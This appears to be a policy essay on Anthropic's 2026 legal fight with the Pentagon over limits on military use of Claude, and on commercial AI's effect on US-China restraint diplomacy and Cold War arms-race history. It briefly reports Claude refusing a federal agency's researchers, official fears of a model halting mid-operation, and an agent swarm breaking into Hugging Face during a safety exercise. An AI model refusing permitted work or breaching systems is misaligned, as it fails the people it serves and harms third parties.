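Anthropic sued on March 9, in California over one statute and in the federal appeals court in Washington over the other. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. By then the Pentagon had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into Claude after delivery and tamper with it, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining objection was that officials did not trust a company that criticized them in the press. Lin found that they had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

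The Washington court reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. Applying a 2018 law on federal supply chains, it asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model would stop carrying out requests in the middle of an operation. It did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but held that the law does not require them. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

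Part of the evidence for that fear was thin. The government cited Claude's refusal of researchers' requests at a federal agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked quickly to fix the problem. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority also found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. The same is true of every other lab, including OpenAI and Google.

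Meanwhile the Pentagon was removing Claude more slowly than it had announced. Hegseth's original six-month deadline was August 27. Later memos moved it to September 2 and then September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo, from April, no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. On July 9 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1. The New York Times was probably describing this order when it reported in August that the Air Force had since told contractors they could wait.

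In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No ruling on the request had been reported by the start of December 2026, and Anthropic was still shut out of the Pentagon's own systems and contracts. It can still sell to defense contractors for their other work.

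The Pentagon has not softened its position on Anthropic. "They're definitely supply chain risks," Michael told CNBC on November 20, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield-management software, a much broader restriction than the two uses in the court record. He may have been thinking of older terms or reading the ban on autonomous warfare very broadly.

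### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI's classified agreement also covers mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its wording suggests that the Pentagon did not give OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic. The clause OpenAI published in February bans its models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If the Pentagon changed its policy to stop requiring human approval of targets for a certain kind of drone, the ban would no longer cover that drone. Anthropic's ban would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it.

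In practice, lawful-use terms let the government set the limits, and the company promises to respect whatever it decides. A defender can argue that this is how democracies ought to work, since voters can remove a president but not OpenAI's chief executive. A foreign government also learns very little from OpenAI's restrictions that it couldn't already learn from American law and policy.

Less is publicly known about Google. In February 2025 it dropped a pledge, made after the Maven protests, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its classified agreement of May 2026 is also for "lawful operational use", but the Pentagon's announcement did not include the terms.

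### Free to refuse, and punished for it

Anthropic's dispute with the US government would be hard to imagine in China. Its chief executive publicly refused the defense secretary, and the company took the government to court and won half the case. In November 2026 it listed its shares at a value of almost $2 trillion while the dispute continued. When Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized Chinese financial regulators in October 2020, they halted the stock market listing of his company Ant Group within two weeks, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. No Chinese AI company is known to have openly refused the PLA. In 2019 Kania named the freedom to choose whether to work with the military as one of America's main advantages, and on this evidence American companies still have that freedom.

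But the government did more than take its business elsewhere. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million. Hegseth's order, as he announced it, would have cut the company off from every business that supplies the US military, including the cloud providers that run its models. Lin temporarily blocked the designation within a month and permanently struck down the boycott in August, but a smaller company might not have survived the uncertainty. Anthropic argues that the surviving designation leaves any American firm open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

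The US government can also take a frontier model off the market quickly. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. Harris and Cho do not link the episode to the Pentagon dispute.

Both accounts are true of Anthropic, but a Chinese planner cares less about Anthropic's rights than about whether the American military can get the best models. Suppose each of four labs has an independent 50% chance of refusing a given demand. The chance that all four refuse is one in 16. If the treatment of Anthropic lowers each lab's chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all four refuse falls to one in 625. The labs' decisions are not fully independent, since employees at several companies might object to the same thing,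 so a joint refusal is more likely than this. Still, a country's military may be able to count on at least one lab agreeing even if every lab is free to refuse.

The Pentagon kept using Claude in operations against Iran even after Anthropic's refusal and the collapse of the talks, according to CNBC.

The United States does not have China's system, in which the party has a presence inside companies and no court would side with a company against it. But in government access to frontier models, which matters most for a security dilemma, the two countries are more alike than their laws suggest. The dispute probably made them look even more alike to Chinese observers, because it showed what the US government would do to a company that refused its demands.

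### Alibaba, Baidu and BYD

The Pentagon keeps a list of companies that it thinks are part of China's civil-military fusion. Congress created the list, usually called the 1260H list, in Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021. The latest version adds Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD.

Sources date the addition differently because the Pentagon published the list more than once. In February 2026 it posted a version naming the three companies and withdrew it within minutes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Accuses Alibaba, Baidu of Aiding China’s Military* (2026). The official version became public on June 8, and the Federal Register's *Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives June 10 as its formal publication date.

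The Pentagon's list of companies with alleged Chinese military ties now has 188 names, up from about 130. Being listed is not a sanction, but Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* reports that the law barred the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies from the end of June 2026, and will bar it from buying their products through others from 2027. This shuts Alibaba out of Pentagon business over its alleged help to the Chinese military. Anthropic is also shut out, because it would not help the US military on the Pentagon's terms.

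The Pentagon's stated grounds for listing these companies are weak. It cited Alibaba's affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the whole technology sector, but did not say that the company had sold the PLA anything. It gave the same reason for Baidu and BYD. Mint's *Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are now US-designated military companies in a blacklist* notes that this argument does not depend on a direct relationship with the military. Alibaba and Baidu deny the charge. WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026) reports that the robot maker Unitree is on the list because it received government help through a scheme for innovative small firms. In 2022, Unitree joined Boston Dynamics and other robotics companies in promising not to arm their general-purpose robots.

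The Pentagon may have better evidence that it has not published. It also argues more broadly that Beijing could draw on almost any large company if it wished, so a company's clean record proves little. Kania's work partly supports this, since she thought Chinese companies probably could not refuse the way an American company could.

If Beijing applied the same criteria to American labs, they would easily meet them. OpenAI, Google and xAI have Pentagon contracts, which is more than is alleged about Alibaba in the published grounds. Anthropic might qualify even now. It released Mythos 5 to a small group of companies "in collaboration with" the US government, which could be enough under a test that requires only ties to a civilian ministry.

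A test that both Alibaba and Anthropic meet reflects a cautious government's worst-case assumptions, so it cannot show whether either country's companies are under state control. If Chinese planners make the same assumptions, they will count a lab as linked to the military even if it turns down the Pentagon, because they will judge it by what its models can do and what Washington could make it hand over.

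## Whether commercial AI in the US military weakens American diplomacy for restraint

Restraint diplomacy, the effort to agree on limits or norms for military AI, has so far produced declarations, UN votes and promises between leaders, but no treaty. Critics fear that the labs' defense work makes even these harder to secure, because a government that is filling its own headquarters with commercial models is less persuasive when it urges caution. The timing does not fit this explanation well, since China rejected American-backed texts before any lab supplied the Pentagon, and the United States turned against restraint after a change of president.

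### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The main American limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews in an emergency. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target.

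The International Committee of the Red Cross, cited in Zhang Aoran's study for Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, regards the directive's key term, "appropriate", as a flexible concept and not a fixed standard. The flexibility has a military purpose, because a ship's gun has to fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor can decide, while a drone hunting trucks near a village doesn't have to act that fast. The directive also applies to weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover a language model that ranks targets for an officer, even if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion.

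In May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst told a Senate hearing that the Pentagon's policies lagged behind its technology. She worried that AI-driven targeting and autonomous munitions were coming together at a pace not foreseen when the directive was written. Michael, the under secretary for research, agreed that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", citing better technology, new threats and lessons from Iran.

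In an update, the Pentagon could add rules for models that recommend targets, or it could let forces field autonomous weapons after fewer reviews. Other governments have no say in the choice, and a later defense secretary can reverse it.

### Three summits and the votes in New York

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the US and China, endorsed its general call for responsible use. At the same summit, the US State Department launched a separate Political Declaration. Under the declaration, governments should check that military AI is lawful, test it thoroughly, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

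The February 2023 version of the American text asked governments to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version that opened for endorsement that November left out this request.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" that did mention human control of nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing declaration. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

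Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014. Any one country can block a result because the talks require consensus, so supporters of a treaty took the issue to the General Assembly, which can pass resolutions by majority vote, though they are not legally binding.

| Date | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The Hague call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
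| November 2023 | Political Declaration | Sponsored | Did not endorse |
| December 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | For | Abstained |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| December 2024 | UN resolution on military AI | For | For |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
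| February 2026 | A Coruña declaration | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons and said their countries should develop military AI prudently, according to the White House. Meta and Anthropic had announced their first defense deals earlier that month. The deals didn't stop the two leaders from agreeing, but they were too new and too small to be much of a test of whether such contracts weaken diplomacy.

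China's position did not change in a way that the contracts could explain. Before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta began supplying the Pentagon, China had already abstained from voting on autonomous weapons and turned down both the Political Declaration and the Seoul blueprint. Two months after China rejected the Seoul text, Xi accepted its main point about nuclear weapons in a meeting with the American president. Beijing may have objected less to the idea than to joining a text that Washington and its allies had shaped.

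The United States voted for the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but voted against the one in 2025, along with Russia, North Korea and Israel. If the labs' work has damaged American diplomacy for restraint, the damage should be visible in this change of vote.

### The change of administration

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the Pentagon signed its first direct contracts with four labs that summer. Both came before the December vote on autonomous weapons, so timing alone cannot show which of them explains it, but the administration's other decisions can. In February 2025 it refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris, which was mostly about civilian uses. In March it voted against a UN resolution creating an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, in which no AI company had any interest. The administration would probably have opposed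 a resolution on autonomous weapons whether or not ChatGPT was on the Pentagon's networks.

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump still said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

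The labs may still have had some influence, because they supported an administration policy that treats AI as a contest with China and leaves little room for limits. But no lab is known to have asked Washington to vote against the UN resolution, and the labs' published positions on autonomous weapons are stricter than the government's.

### Credibility abroad

Using commercial AI does not by itself contradict what Washington has asked of other militaries. The Political Declaration assumes that armed forces will adopt AI, and a model on a classified network is consistent with it as long as the Pentagon tests the model and keeps officers responsible for the results. The contracts could do harm most simply if the US military used AI carelessly, because American diplomats would then have trouble asking other militaries to be careful.

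The US would contradict the declaration if it rushed past the tests and reviews that the declaration recommends. When Hegseth introduced his AI strategy in January 2026, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", which may include some of those tests and reviews. The war with Iran also raises the question of haste, because Maven reportedly helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. One team working around the clock would have had about four minutes for each target, while ten teams dividing the work would have had about 42. The total therefore doesn't show that anyone was careless, but a foreign diplomat could reasonably ask how many teams worked on the targets.

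Part of that damage to American credibility comes from Palantir, which makes Maven, and part from the decision to go to war. The best evidence that the labs' work has given Beijing a talking point is that China's Defense Ministry complained in March about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies as well as about the war. But I think the loss is small, because China had already declined the American declaration.

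The response of countries that took the declaration seriously would be a better test of whether the contracts weaken American diplomacy. None is known to have withdrawn its endorsement over the contracts, and most American allies later voted for the 2025 resolution without the United States. The drop from about 60 endorsements in Seoul to 35 in A Coruña looks like stronger evidence of harm, but Reuters reported that delegates in Spain blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, which had many larger causes than commercial AI.

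### Promises that no one can inspect

Once a model is on a classified network, no foreign government can see what the military does with it. Zhang notes that even some members of Congress struggle to get the technical details. A treaty limiting how armies use such models would be very hard to verify.

How much the military's use of commercial AI weakens diplomacy for restraint depends on what an agreement restricts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development, where either might secretly break the pause. The agreement can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than that country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later could reach a decisive lead faster, and the other would need closer monitoring to catch it in time. In Gan's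 example, which uses assumed rather than estimated payoffs, the pause can last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation impossible even at the start.

Inspectors could check a pause like this by counting chips and auditing data centers, but checking a rule about military use would expose military secrets. Gan's model omits this loss of secrecy, so the drawbacks of verifying limits on military use would be even greater than it assumes. By this reasoning, most such limits would never take effect.

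The labs did not create this verification problem. Maven's image analysis was secret before it contained a language model, and the PLA's targeting software is secret too. Even if every lab cancelled its contracts, Chinese inspectors still could not see how American officers use their software. But general-purpose models do make one kind of agreement harder. Two governments could each agree to give up a program built only for targeting, and both would know what they had given up. If they instead agreed to stop using a model for targeting but kept it for writing memos, each would have to trust its own officers and the other side's not to ask it for targeting help.

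The military's use of commercial suppliers has also made some information public. A lawsuit forced the release of hundreds of pages of contract paperwork, Anthropic's court case put the terms for military use of Claude on the public record, and journalists obtained some of Google's terms. Outsiders know much less about who may use DeepSeek at a PLA headquarters, and for what. The US disclosures are more than the public usually learns about a missile's targeting code, but they would not let Beijing verify a treaty.

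Some promises are worth making even if neither side can verify them. Neither Biden nor Xi could check that the other was keeping software out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. But each had his own good reasons to keep it out, so he had less need for proof that the other would do the same.

### Lawful use as the only limit

The Pentagon wants its suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the agreement Google signed in April 2026 allows "any lawful government purpose" and states that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. Google cannot veto the government's lawful decisions.

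The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation in Google's contract as it is in Directive 3000.09. OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons is tied to Pentagon policy, so it would loosen if the Pentagon loosened the directive.

The US could hurt its diplomacy for restraint by the example it sets. If the strongest military insists that its own country's law is the only limit it will accept on its use of AI, other militaries can take the same position. A Chinese official could promise that the PLA will use AI only for lawful purposes, but that would mean very little because the party controls what Chinese law says.

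But the pressure on the labs began because they had tried to set narrower limits. Arms makers don't normally tell an army which targets it may shoot. If all the frontier labs had stayed away from the Pentagon, its contracts would contain no company-imposed ban on autonomous weapons. Anyone who blames the labs for letting their limits erode has to compare the result with a world in which the military used other software without such limits.

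A company's limits on military use of its AI can also support a norm of human control. Diplomats arguing for that norm can cite Anthropic's judgment that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is useful evidence because the company could have earned money by claiming the opposite. OpenAI and Google have written weaker versions of the same limit into their agreements. When several leading suppliers treat human supervision as normal, a government that wants to do without it has to justify that choice.

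These limits have not proved durable, as the reversals at Google and OpenAI show. Amodei himself accepts that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Only governments can make such limits last, though companies can keep them for a while and show that they are workable.

### An industry with a stake against limits

Companies that sell military AI may oppose rules that would reduce those sales. The frontier labs have little reason to do so yet, because their known defense contracts are a small part of their revenue.

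Makers of autonomous weapons have a far stronger motive than AI labs to oppose limits on those weapons. The administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion in a single year. If Congress approved even a tenth of that, firms such as Anduril would depend on a market that a treaty might shrink. A lab whose model translates an operator's voice commands for autonomous drones would have a similar but smaller interest.

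It may be too early to see the effect. The labs' direct contracts date from 2025, and companies usually take years to become dependent on a customer. The contracts also gave the labs a way to influence the Pentagon's AI strategy, since the labs agreed to comment on it. How they have used this opportunity is not public.

Executives in the industry want different things, and some have changed their emphasis. Alexandr Wang, who in 2025 urged Trump to win "the AI War", now runs AI at Meta. On November 22, 2026, he published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence. VOA quotes the essay as calling for AI researchers to depart from "the default path". The essay was about the technology in general, not weapons, so it doesn't show how Meta would respond to a treaty on military AI.

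### What China has offered

China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. The ban would apply to almost nothing, although it sounds stricter than the American position. In a paper that year, China described such weapons as lethal, free of human involvement from start to finish, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in whom they kill, and able to learn in ways their makers did not expect. A drone that an officer can call back would fall outside this description.

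China's stated position rules out only weapons that nobody can stop, so a swarm of aircraft that an operator can recall does not violate it. Analysts often contrast this position with what the PLA buys. For instance, the PLA has asked suppliers for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once. VOA quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, who says the PLA wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. But the larger gap is between what foreigners think China's position rules out and what it does rule out.

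The PLA's purchases and the dispute over Taiwan would make China a difficult partner even if American companies stayed out of defense. In July 2024 Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but they did not hold a second round that year. The labs had not yet signed their defense contracts, so the contracts cannot have caused either setback.

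China also resists limits that would keep it behind. It has consistently refused three-way talks on cutting nuclear weapons, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The same may be true of AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. A country in that position has reason to accept rules about accidents, which require it to give up little, and to avoid rules that would preserve the American lead.

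### The incident channel and the meeting in Shenzhen

By September 2026 OpenAI's models were on classified networks, the Pentagon had cleared seven more companies, and its use of AI had spread. The US and China still agreed to more diplomacy on AI that month, which suggests that the labs' work is not fatal to it. After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

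The agreement had little detail. The White House did not say when the channel would start working, which incidents would count, or what each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Specialists interviewed by VOA mostly had civilian cases in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country, and added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should be reported quickly to both leaders.

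The people in charge were also economic officials. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges on AI during trade consultations a few days before the September summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead American negotiator, worked out the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Neither commands troops, so their talks were an unusual setting for deciding how militaries use AI, though perhaps an easier one than a meeting of generals.

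On November 10 Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on November 19. No separate formal session of the dialogue appears to have taken place by the end of November, so the Shenzhen meeting may have been the promised exchange.

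Military use did come up, if Bessent's account is right. He told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI, or "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). He said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. The Straits Times carried his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

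The evidence for this agreement is weaker than for the one in Lima. VOA points out that it appears in no written statement from the talks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the remarks it reports do not mention armed forces. Trump announced on November 20 that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

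Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways. Requiring a human in "any military decisions" would be a strict rule, probably stricter than Directive 3000.09. But in the same interview he said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. Under this narrower version, a general could order an invasion and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, which would permit the fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic refused to supply Claude for.

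Even so, these talks show that the US and China can discuss restraint while commercial models run on American classified networks. They don't show whether the two governments would have agreed on more if the labs had not taken defense contracts. McGuire thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most that the relationship allowed. If so, the contracts did little harm to diplomacy, because Taiwan, trade and mutual suspicion had already limited what the two governments could agree on.

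Frontier AI may also have helped start the talks. China proposed a formal channel in the spring, amid its alarm over Mythos. In July, a swarm of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Incidents like the break-in gave both governments a shared problem, but they came from the models and not from their military use, so labs that refused all defense work could still have caused them.

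Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written version of what Bessent described would have to define "major operation" and specify whether a person must approve each target or only the order to attack.

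## What the Cold War shows about contractors and arms racing

Military contractors profit from fear of foreign threats, so critics of the labs often conclude that contractors drive arms races. The Cold War is the best test of that claim, because the US government has since declassified many records showing what its officials knew and who was trying to persuade them.

President Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, made the best-known version of the claim in his farewell address in January 1961. He thought the United States needed its large permanent arms industry, but he warned against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of the military-industrial complex, his name for the armed forces and their suppliers. By including "unsought," he allowed for influence that nobody had planned. If officers, company managers and members of Congress from factory towns all gain from a new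 bomber, they will push for it without coordinating.

Eisenhower also warned that a "scientific-technological elite" could capture public policy. An AI lab that advises the Pentagon on strategy but earns little from it is closer to that elite than to an arms maker.

### From one contract to the next

In the early 1970s the political scientist James Kurth described what he called the follow-on imperative. When a factory with thousands of skilled workers is finishing its last order for a military aircraft, the company wants to keep the factory busy, local members of Congress want to save the jobs, and the Pentagon fears losing skills that would take years to rebuild. The government therefore tends to award the factory a new contract at about the time the old one ends, often for a similar weapon, even if the enemy has done nothing new. Lockheed, for example, built the Navy's Polaris missile,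 then Poseidon, then Trident.

The fear of losing skills has some basis. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* warns that closing production lines with nothing scheduled to replace them could shrink a "national asset".

A frontier lab has no production line that would stand idle without Pentagon orders, because its engineers and data centers would serve other customers. But a change in purchasing rules could create a weaker version of the imperative. The Pentagon buys much of its new technology through "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid the normal contracting rules. Since 2016, it has been able to put a successful prototype from such an agreement into production without holding another competition. These follow-on production awards rose from $1.2 billion in fiscal 2021 to $2.2 billion in fiscal 2024, according to the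 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The labs' 2025 awards were for prototypes and run for two years, so the Pentagon will soon have to decide what follows them. If it renews them without good evidence that the prototypes worked, that would support Kurth's argument.

### Four missiles

The other main way sellers might drive an arms race is threat inflation, or describing an enemy as stronger than the evidence supports. The best-documented case is the missile gap of 1957 to 1961, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

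The Soviet Union announced its first successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies lowered their forecasts in February 1960. The table compares these forecasts with the true numbers, which analysts worked out later. The true numbers are from Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA documents and essays.

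| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The main forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high, and the December 1957 one was 125 times too high. The agencies corrected themselves only in September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) records their new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers at the time and their forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963, which turned out to be right.

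The missile gap favoured the United States, probably from as early as 1959. Sputnik and the Soviet missile test had prompted Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs, including 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and another 656 missiles on Polaris submarines.

The false forecasts cannot explain all of this, because Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept building for years after they knew the gap did not exist. The programmes had momentum by then, as Kurth would expect, but crises over Berlin and Cuba also gave both presidents reasons to want a large force.

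Moscow was slow to compete in ICBMs. In 1963 American analysts thought it was not trying to match the United States in numbers of missiles and bombers (Office of the Historian, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, 1963). The Soviet Union had built far more launch positions for shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) agreed with the strategist Albert Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads about as much as it informs, even though each superpower followed the other's programmes closely. The Soviet Union had caught up in ICBMs by about 1970. Whether it did so because of the American build-up is a question for statistical tests of US–Soviet arming.

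### The man from Convair

Convair, a division of General Dynamics, made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. One of its senior executives, Thomas Lanphier, had worked for Stuart Symington in the Air Force. Symington was now a Democratic senator and a leading critic of Eisenhower's defense policy. In August 1958 he took Lanphier to see CIA director Allen Dulles, and they argued that Dulles had underestimated the Soviet missile program. They did not persuade him, so Symington went to the president, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. In his *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington concluded that American missile programs were inadequate.

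Time's *Atlas at the Gap* described a plan to fill the missile gap with more Atlases. Convair stood to gain if the president agreed, but the plan's supporters had not yet persuaded the Air Force's top commanders. Time also reported that Eisenhower privately suspected "overzealous missilemakers" of stirring up demand in Congress and among the public.

Lanphier eventually resigned from Convair amid allegations that he was drumming up business for it, and spent six months campaigning in public. In GBH's *Interview with Thomas Lanphier* (1986), he denied any political motive but acknowledged that Eisenhower saw him as an example of the military-industrial complex's undue influence.

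The timing limits Lanphier's share of the blame. The intelligence agencies had forecast 500 Soviet missiles eight months before the August meeting, so Convair did not invent the gap. The agencies' forecasts also fell over the next two years, while Lanphier was pushing for higher ones.

Other people from industry helped to lower the estimates of Soviet missile numbers. In August 1959 Dulles consulted a panel led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, with members from the armed services and other companies. The panel members concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, whereas the agencies had earlier believed it was a crash effort. They still thought the Soviets could have up to 500 missiles by late 1962. American contractors also explained to CIA analysts what it took to deploy missiles. One analyst used this to estimate that a Soviet force of 500 might need as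 many as half a million construction workers, and he had seen no sign of them.

Convair was not the main beneficiary either. The Air Force retired Convair's Atlas ICBMs by 1965 and relied mainly on Minuteman, for which Boeing was the lead contractor. An alarm raised by one company can enrich its competitor, so a company's profits are poor evidence that it caused the alarm.

### Rival services, an election and a Soviet bluff

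The armed services also had a stake in the estimates of Soviet missiles. In a 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. A large Soviet force would have given the Air Force many more targets and a reason to buy more missiles and bombers. A small one would have suggested that the Navy's Polaris submarines, which were hard to attack, might be enough to deter an attack.

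Budget interests may therefore explain much of the difference between 50 and 200. But everyone's estimate was more than ten times too high, including those of the Army and Navy, which had reason to prefer a low number.

The Air Force resisted lower estimates of the Soviet ICBM force the longest. Officers in its Strategic Air Command (SAC), the nuclear bomber and missile force, suggested that the Russians were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. In September 1961, when the other agencies had cut their estimate to 25 or fewer, the Air Force's intelligence chief still put the number at about 50.

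However, the Air Force did not always want what its suppliers were selling. Day's *Of myths and missiles* reports that General Curtis LeMay insisted the Soviets could have large numbers of missiles in places American aircraft had not photographed. Although a large Soviet threat was useful to him, he did not want Convair's Atlas missile as the response. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* recounts that he considered the Atlas an extravagant boondoggle and had ranked ballistic missiles last among SAC's funding priorities when he ran it.

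Party politics spread the error. Officials leaked the more alarming estimates, and Democrats used them to accuse Eisenhower of neglecting the country's defenses. Symington and his allies in the Senate had heard only the Air Force's figures and did not know how far the agencies disagreed. John Kennedy repeated the accusation in the 1960 presidential campaign. Dulles briefed him on Soviet missiles that July, but the official forecast was still 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, so he could not have learned from the briefing that the gap was imaginary.

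Moscow encouraged the mistake. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. Two years later, a Soviet colonel spying for the West reported that senior generals thought he was bluffing. The bluff may have made Washington more cautious for a time, but it also helped Americans who wanted to build more missiles. The Pentagon's talk of an "AI-first fighting force" could have the same effect in Beijing if the PLA believes it.

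The CIA itself attributes its overestimate mainly to missing evidence. Its analysts could see Soviet test launches but not factories or most of the places where missiles might be. They reasonably decided that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not prove there were none, but then mistakenly assumed a large and steady build-up.

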